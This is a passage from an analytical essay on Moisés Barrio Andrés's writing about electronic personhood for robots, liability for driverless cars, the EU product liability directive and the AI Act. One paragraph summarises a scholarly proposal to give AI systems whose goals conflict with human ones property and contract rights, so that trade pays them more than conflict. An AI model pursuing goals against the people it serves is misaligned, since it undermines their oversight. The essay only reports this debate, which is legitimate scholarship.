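He could answer that the law can appoint representatives, as New Zealand did for the river. A representative could then accept court papers for a robot and manage its account. But he would be partly conceding the objection, since a human would now be acting for the robot, and a court could ask why that person or the owner shouldn't pay instead.

The RENFORCE post reports further doubts from a seminar in Utrecht. Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status, since it would require a new regime of civil law. Even if the EU lacks that power, a national parliament could legislate, as Spain's did for the lagoon. The post also describes "autonomous" as hard to define. The resolution relies on a robot's ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, but even the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which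 cells live or die by a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions. A register of electronic persons would need a clearer test, since a machine's legal status would depend on it.

### Liability law and the makers' escape

Most jurists who reject the electronic person think that existing liability law can already deal with harm caused by robots. Barrio Andrés fairly quotes their position that there is no need to complicate the system if courts can attribute the harm by objective criteria and correctly identify the people responsible. Méndez Serrano (2024) thinks it highly likely that the law already has everything it needs and only requires clarification. Barrio Andrés replies that it is hard to trace an accident to one of a robot's many makers. This difficulty supports easier rules of proof, or liability without fault, at least as much as it supports creating a new kind of legal person.

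A more serious danger is that the people who profit from a robot would stop paying for its accidents. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. Barrio Andrés's insurance requirement reduces this danger. But in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots* (2024), he lists the limited liability of shareholders among the benefits of corporate personality and says that a robotic person could bring similar ones. Limited liability would bring the danger back, because it shifts losses from shareholders to unpaid creditors. A bank can ask for a guarantee before lending to a company, but a pedestrian injured by a robot has no chance to negotiate beforehand.

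In an example with invented figures, a registered delivery robot injures a pedestrian and causes 30,000 euros of harm. Its insurance covers 20,000 euros. In two of the cases below, the robot also has 4,000 euros of its own in an account.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Robot pays | Owner pays | Victim is left with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The owner is liable and the robot is a thing | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
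| Only the robot is liable, and it has no money | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Only the robot is liable, and it has 4,000 euros | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| The robot is liable first and the owner owes the rest | 20,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| The robot is a thing and the policy covers 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the robot is liable, the victim loses money that the owner would otherwise have paid. If the owner has to cover the shortfall, the victim is paid in full, but the only effect of legal personality is that the robot pays before the owner does. The robot's 4,000 euros would also come from its owner, who either put the money in the account or let the robot keep its earnings. Barrio Andrés's proposal doesn't settle whether the owner would have to cover the shortfall.

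Legal personality does help the victim in one case, when the robot had no defect, the owner was careful and the law requires fault. A liability policy normally pays only what the insured person owes. The owner here owes nothing, so the insurer pays nothing and the victim bears the whole 30,000 euros. If the robot were a person with a duty to pay for any damage it caused, and the policy covered that duty, the insurer would have to pay 20,000 euros. A legislature could help the victim more by making the owner strictly liable, since the owner would then owe the remaining 10,000 euros as well.

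Ordinary company law already offers something close to the electronic person. An entrepreneur can set up a company that owns a single robot, makes contracts, pays tax and appears in court. Shipowners have long put each ship in its own company, partly to protect their other assets if one ship has an accident. A new status would have to offer the public something that these companies don't. In Barrio Andrés's proposal, that would probably be the register and the insurance, but both could apply to robots that remain property. In 2017 the Parliament listed them as options separate from personality.

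### Slaves, married women and animals

Barrio Andrés ends the 2024 article by comparing the robotic person with other changes in legal status. The law once treated human beings as things. Until a reform in May 1975, married women in Spain needed their husbands' consent to perform legal acts. Many states still punish homosexuality. Since 2021, the Spanish Civil Code has described animals as living beings with feelings. He concludes that legal status depends on time and culture, and that an electronic person would be no stranger than some of what the law has already accepted.

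The examples show that legislatures can redraw the boundaries of status, but not that they should move this one. Slavery was wrong because enslaved people already had lives, interests and dignity that the law refused to recognise. Barrio Andrés agrees that human personality exists before the law recognises it. On that view, abolition corrected an error about people, whereas an electronic person would be a tool for handling claims and contracts. He doesn't say that a delivery robot suffers any injustice by being property. The comparison relies on the moral weight of cases that have little in common with his practical proposal, and some readers will reasonably find it offensive.

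The reform on animals supports the case against personhood, because it shows that the law can give something special treatment without making it a person. Animals are now more than ordinary things, and property rules apply to them only where compatible with their nature, but they did not become legal persons. The Mar Menor lagoon is a closer precedent, since it did receive legal personality. But the purpose there was to protect the lagoon from people, and anyone may go to court in its defence. The electronic person would exist mainly so that people could claim against the robot, which would require it to have money more than rights.

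### Darling's case for protecting robots

Kate Darling, an American researcher on robots and society, gives a different reason for special legal treatment, based on how people respond to robots. She observes that people readily attribute feelings to robots, as they do to animals, and above all to social robots designed to provoke that reaction. She asks whether the law should prohibit abusing such machines, since perhaps a society shouldn't tolerate cruelty towards something its members regard as almost human, and watching the abuse may itself cause people pain.

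Darling's argument covers a different set of robots. It might include a cuddly companion that never signs a contract, but not a trading program that could ruin an investor. It also has nothing to do with who pays for accidents. Lambea Rueda objects that robots have no feelings, but this leaves much of Darling's argument unanswered because it doesn't depend on their having any.

In *Cuestiones actuales*, Barrio Andrés treats the two arguments separately and considers Darling's the more plausible basis for giving robots rights. He adds that if people have a duty not to harm a robot, the robot has a corresponding right not to be harmed. That is true only if people owe the duty to the robot. People also have a legal duty not to deface a listed building, but they owe it to the public. A ban on torturing robots could work the same way and leave robots as property.

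### A remote possibility and a useful fiction

In the same article Barrio Andrés says legal personality for robots is "a remote possibility" for now. Existing law treats them as movable property. The only significant exception he sees is Saudi Arabia, which granted citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in 2017. He thinks machines are unlikely to reach the self-awareness and sentience that people associate with a legitimate claim to the rights of a person within the next decade. Yet a page later he defends the robotic person as a legal fiction that could be as useful as the company.

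The two 2024 articles are consistent if one uses "personality" to mean a moral claim to rights, which is remote for machines, and the other to mean a legal device for allocating debts, which could come sooner. But Barrio Andrés doesn't clearly separate these senses. He infers from robots' lack of consciousness that legal personality is remote, then complains that this obstacle makes it hard to compensate victims. Companies aren't conscious either, so lack of consciousness shouldn't be an obstacle if he only wants a useful legal fiction. He also fears that without personality it may be impossible to ban certain uses of robots, such as sexual uses linked to child abuse, but a legislature can apply that ban to the people who make, sell or use the machines.

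His evidence on copyright is also weaker than it looks. Courts in Spain and the EU have refused to treat an AI system as an author, and he contrasts them with a Chinese court that protected a text written by AI. But the Chinese court gave the copyright to Tencent, the company behind the software, rather than to the program itself.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, comes closer to his practical argument. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant piece by piece. They want to use it to solve particular problems without first deciding whether an AI agent is conscious. For example, it could give people who contract with an agent an identifiable party that can be sanctioned. This is a clearer version of the distinction that Barrio Andrés needs, but it doesn't solve the problem of the delivery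 robot, since a sanction compensates nobody unless the agent has money or someone else pays for it.

The American scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for some of the same rights for a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024. They argue that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims for harm, because they think systems whose goals conflict with human ones would then gain more from trade than from conflict. Their proposal requires AI systems to have enforceable rights against human beings, including the right to keep what they earn, whereas Barrio Andrés's electronic person is chiefly a debtor.

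A 2024 Utah law bars the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. It also excludes animals, plants and bodies of water, so a lagoon like the Mar Menor could not become a legal person there either.

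## Liability for autonomous machines and the EU AI Act

Most of Barrio Andrés's proposals for robots would work without electronic personhood. In *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*, he asks who should pay for accidents under ordinary liability law. He concentrates on driverless cars because they already raise the question of who is liable when a machine does something nobody expected. Courts have said little on this question.

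### A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian

Barrio Andrés's arguments are easiest to follow through a hypothetical case in which a driverless taxi carrying a passenger across Madrid runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

Under a fault rule, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving taxi has to show that somebody was careless. But the engineers may have tested the software properly, the taxi firm may have maintained the car, and the software may have learned to do something that none of them foresaw. Barrio Andrés regards such learning as a feature rather than an error, because a robot may need it for complex tasks. He therefore doubts that the designer deserves blame for including it. It is also hard to blame the operator for poor supervision, since the behaviour can appear without warning.

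Barrio Andrés thinks it would be absurd to make passengers in a driverless taxi pay for the car's mistakes, as if they were its insurers, because they never have control of it. Partly automated cars do hand control back to a person when they meet something they cannot handle, but he expects people to be less ready for this the more rarely it happens.

To choose among the others, he borrows a rule from economics that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. The taxi firm is a candidate because it chose which robotaxi to buy. He finds the maker more plausible, because it built the hardware, designed or selected the software, and is best placed to decide how much to spend on testing.

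That works well when the software causes an accident by running a red light, but less well for other accidents. The taxi firm decides where and in what weather the cars operate, and how often to clean the sensors. Sometimes one company both develops the driving system and runs the taxis, as Waymo does in the United States, so the victim doesn't have to choose between developer and operator.

In *La responsabilidad jurídica de los programadores por los daños causados*, Zornoza Somolinos (2016) concluded that traditional Spanish rules make the programmer solely liable for what an autonomous agent does. Barrio Andrés makes the more practical argument that an individual programmer rarely sets the testing budget and could seldom pay for a serious injury.

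Barrio Andrés says that the fault rule in Spain's Civil Code will become uncertain for driverless cars, because it is hard to say who the driver is and whether that person is liable when the car runs a red light by itself. He is right about the driver, but the main obstacle is Spain's motor liability statute, which already makes drivers pay for injuries to people because of the risk that driving creates. Drivers avoid liability only by proving that the victim alone was to blame, or that the cause was force majeure unrelated to the driving or the workings of the car. A mechanical failure doesn't count as force majeure. A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi would therefore rarely need to prove carelessness, but the statute places the duty to pay on a driver, and the taxi has none. EU technical rules from 2022, which Barrio Andrés describes, already let manufacturers seek approval for vehicles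 that nobody drives or supervises.

He also cites Martin Ebers, who expects the keeper of the vehicle to bear most of the liability in Germany, and extends this conclusion to most EU countries, including Spain. But the German statute makes the keeper strictly liable, whereas the Spanish statute places liability first on the driver, so Spain would probably have to amend its law to get the German result.

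Barrio Andrés gives more space to American law, where the outcome can depend on how a state defines a design defect. The victim must show either that the product was less safe than consumers reasonably expect or that a safer, affordable design existed, depending on the test. The second test requires expensive experts and information that the maker holds. He thinks the first doesn't suit driverless cars, because consumers have no clear expectations about opaque technical components. He doesn't mention that EU law also defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect. European courts consider what the public may fairly expect rather than what buyers actually had in mind, which weakens his objection but doesn't remove it.

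A car that is safer on average can still be more dangerous for some people. Barrio Andrés considers the possibility that driverless cars will protect their passengers but hit more pedestrians, and says a higher risk to children should make legislators hesitate. He doesn't want passengers to choose whose safety comes first. He also doesn't trust Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged whom a car should spare. The site supplies facts that no car could know, such as a victim's occupation, and it treats one person's choice in an emergency as if it were a good general rule.

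### From fault to strict liability

Barrio Andrés expects traffic law to move from fault towards strict liability or some form of risk management. Victims would claim against the builder of the vehicle or the maker of its software. He also considers an idea he takes from Froomkin, a general fund financed by manufacturers, users or everybody. He is interested in a proposal by the American scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin to replace lawsuits over accidents involving autonomous vehicles with an administrative compensation scheme. In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica*, Barrio Andrés describes wider product liability as the minimum that is urgently needed.

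Barrio Andrés leaves open the choice between a compensation fund and strict liability. A fund could pay the pedestrian without anyone having to find a defect, but it would give manufacturers little reason to improve their cars unless those whose cars had more accidents paid more into it. Strict liability gives them that reason, though the pedestrian may still need a lawsuit.

Barrio Andrés wrote in 2024 that two relevant EU proposals, the AI Liability Directive and a directive on product liability, had stalled after the June elections to the European Parliament. The first, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in national courts, had stalled. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The second was further along than he suggested, because the Parliament had already approved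 it in March 2024. A note added as his article went to press records its publication as Directive (EU) 2024/2853.

The new directive contains much of what he had asked for. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer stays liable for defects that come from updates under its control. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the Madrid taxi were one of them, a claim could go as follows:

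1. The pedestrian sues the maker of the car and, if it is a different company, the maker of the driving software.
2. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the driving logs.
3. If a defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use, and running a red light may well qualify.
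4. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

The manufacturer is strictly liable only for harm caused by a defect. If a child runs out between parked cars and no vehicle could have stopped in time, the taxi isn't defective and its maker owes nothing. Barrio Andrés blurs the distinction between defect and fault when he says that keepers will pay because fault is difficult to prove against manufacturers. Even under the old 1985 directive, the victim had to prove a defect rather than fault.

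The directive therefore confirms his forecast for defective machines. The EU has not created the fund or made operators strictly liable, although the Parliament called for strict operator liability for high-risk AI in the 2020 resolution that rejected electronic personhood.

Spain has until 9 December 2026 to bring its law into line with the directive, but the end of the legislature in October has made this harder. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted more than 300 pending initiatives that lapsed as a result. The government can still act by decree-law. If Spain misses the deadline, the pedestrian can't sue a private manufacturer directly under the directive, because directives don't by themselves impose duties on private parties. Spanish courts would have to interpret the existing product liability rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

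### What a black box would record

In the Madrid case, the black boxes that Barrio Andrés wants in robots and AI systems could show whether the camera detected the red light, whether the software failed to respond to it, and whether anyone had sent the car a wrong instruction. Those facts would help a court divide liability.

The EU had already decided to require the kind of record Barrio Andrés proposes for driverless cars. The 2019 vehicle regulation that he discusses includes event data recorders among the requirements for automated vehicles. The AI Act adds automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. According to *Comentarios al Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a collective volume that he directed, these logs are meant to help detect risks, monitor products after sale and check that they work properly. The logs cover less than the complete record he proposes, and they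 aren't required for other AI systems. They are also mainly for companies and regulators, so an injured person would usually depend on the product liability directive to see them.

Access to an autonomous machine's data matters as much as recording it. Barrio Andrés mentions that the American company Cruise withdrew its robotaxis after an accident. The accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. The taxi had recorded what happened, but Cruise did not at first tell regulators about the dragging.

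A recorder in a household robot also creates a privacy risk. Barrio Andrés himself worries that cleaning robots send information about their surroundings to manufacturers and that voice devices may let outsiders hear private conversations. Storing all of a robot's activity would add to that risk, and he doesn't say how long the recorder should keep the data or who could read it.

### The human in the loop

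Robots can react much faster than people, which is useful for adjusting an aircraft's controls or cooling a nuclear plant, but they can also make catastrophic mistakes just as fast. Barrio Andrés therefore thinks the law should require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the robot's decisions, wherever a robot can do significant harm. He admits that the person may slow the response so much that the system becomes unsafe or useless.

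Barrio Andrés also warns that the person supervising an autonomous machine may become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A badly designed system may leave its supervisor no time to understand an emergency, yet the supervisor takes the blame when something goes wrong. Barrio Andrés thinks failure is more likely when the work is dull or one person has to watch many machines.

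A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had not been watching the road and so was not simply a scapegoat, but watching a car that mostly drives itself is the kind of tedious task that concerned Elish.

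According to the Barrio Andrés volume, the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but none of these gives a supervisor more time to react. If one employee watched thirty self-driving taxis and got one second's warning, the firm could meet a formal requirement for human oversight without making pedestrians safer. Limiting the number of cars per supervisor would help more, as would requiring cars to be able to stop safely without waiting for the supervisor to respond. Barrio Andrés identifies the danger but doesn't propose a test for whether a supervisor has real control.

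### The AI Act and the two commentaries

Barrio Andrés describes the AI Act as preventive rather than corrective, because it sets safeguards meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. The Act bans some uses, regulates high-risk systems heavily, and leaves low-risk ones to voluntary codes. He illustrates the difference in risk with a spellchecker and a driverless car. In *Cuestiones actuales* he adds that the Act has no specific rules on civil liability, so it doesn't provide compensation for people who are hurt.

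The EU AI Act applies only partly to driverless cars. It classifies AI that serves as a safety component in cars as high-risk, but exempts it from most of the duties that normally follow, because vehicles have their own approval system. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The gap in civil liability has also narrowed since he wrote. Under the new product liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act can therefore help a victim win compensation.

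Besides accidents, he is concerned that a company could exploit an owner's affection for a companion robot to charge for upgrades, or hide advertising in the robot's conversations with children. The Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An unwanted upgrade would probably not cause significant harm, so the buyer would have to rely on consumer law.

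Barrio Andrés edited two multi-author books on the EU AI Act in 2024. The shorter one, *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (Tirant lo Blanch), has 220 pages and six chapters. According to Kubica (2024, *Book review of Moisés Barrio Andrés (dir.)*), Barrio Andrés wrote the first chapter, which covers the concept of AI, the Act's aims and scope, its risk categories and generative AI. The chapters by other contributors cover banned and high-risk systems, general-purpose models, support for innovation, monitoring after sale, and penalties.

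In his chapter, Barrio Andrés criticises the AI Act's definition of AI. The Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but he finds the minimum level unclear. He also objects that the word "designed" could make whether a system counts as AI depend on its creator's intentions, and he prefers the OECD's definition because it concentrates on what a system does. The first objection still holds, since the guidelines the Commission issued in February 2025 leave many cases to individual assessment. The second seems less serious, since a court can infer what a system was designed to do from how it works.

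Other contributors to the book also complain about unclear drafting. Luis Míguez Macho and Marcos Torres Carlos consider the requirements for high-risk systems reasonable, but say it is hard to tell when an independent body must check them. Margarita Castilla Barea finds unnecessary repetition and too few examples.

La Ley published *Comentarios al Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* in October 2024. The book has more than a thousand pages and comments on the Act article by article, including its annexes. The copyright page credits "various authors" and names Barrio Andrés as director, so the book's opinions are not necessarily his own. The commentary on Article 8 suggests dividing high-risk systems into sublevels with different duties, because the category covers very different uses. The proposal is reasonable, since the category includes both software for sorting job applications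 and software for managing the water supply.

The same commentary's list of high-risk uses includes police tools for detecting deepfakes, which were in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final Act. This shows how difficult it was to keep up with the legislation, and practitioners should check such lists against the official text.

Barrio Andrés also wrote the chapter "El Derecho europeo de la inteligencia artificial" (European AI law), which the legal bookseller and publisher Marcial Pons lists in the contents of a collective work.

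### The timetable and Spain's own bill

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due in August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates for high-risk systems in books from 2024 may therefore be out of date.

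The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems are high-risk. According to Economist & Jurist, it published draft guidelines on 19 May to help companies and authorities classify systems. The delay supports Barrio Andrés's complaint that important thresholds were unclear.

The AI Act applies directly in Spain, but a national law is needed to complete the system of authorities and fines. The Council of Ministers approved a preliminary draft on 11 March 2025. As BOE (2026) explains, it accepted a request from the judiciary's governing council to supervise AI systems that could affect the administration of justice, to preserve the courts' independence. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill had reached parliament by June 2026 and that Spain's highest data protection authority had expressed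 concern.

The bill almost certainly lapsed when the legislature ended that autumn. It had been before parliament for only about four months, including the summer recess, and an organic law needs an absolute majority in Congress. The next government would have to present it again. Spain already has an AI supervision agency in A Coruña, but it lacks full enforcement powers without the law.

### The Charter of Digital Rights

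Barrio Andrés helped draft Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government presented in July 2021. esmartcity.es (2020) named him among the experts who began the work in 2020. La Moncloa's *Carta Derechos Digitales*, the official summary, lists him as one of five *ponentes* (rapporteurs) under the coordinator Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo. The collective book on the Charter that Cotino Hueso coordinated also calls him a *ponente*. These sources do not show which passages he wrote, and according to the official summary, the experts did not necessarily agree with every proposal.

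The Charter has 28 headings, including internet access, AI and neurotechnologies, but it is not binding and does not claim to create new fundamental rights. It therefore falls well short of the constitutional right of internet access that Barrio Andrés proposed in 2017. It is more useful as a guide for future legislation. Its section on AI supports human oversight and the right to challenge automated decisions.

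He later examined the subject in a 2023 book on digital rights in Spain, the EU and Latin America. CEPC (2024), a state centre for constitutional studies, listed Carmen Calvo, president of the Consejo de Estado, among the opening speakers in its programme for the book's public presentation in September 2024.

On 21 January 2025 he gave an online seminar on "neurorights", the protection of people's minds and brain data from misuse of technology. The Universitat de València's notice, *Los neuroderechos en la Carta de Derechos Digitales de España* (2025), still described him as an arbitrator and lawyer, so he may have kept those roles longer than his 2023 article signature suggests. On neurotechnologies, Spain's Charter of Digital Rights says only that legislation *may* set conditions to protect a person's identity, free decisions and brain data, so anyone seeking to enforce such a right in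 court would need to rely on another law.
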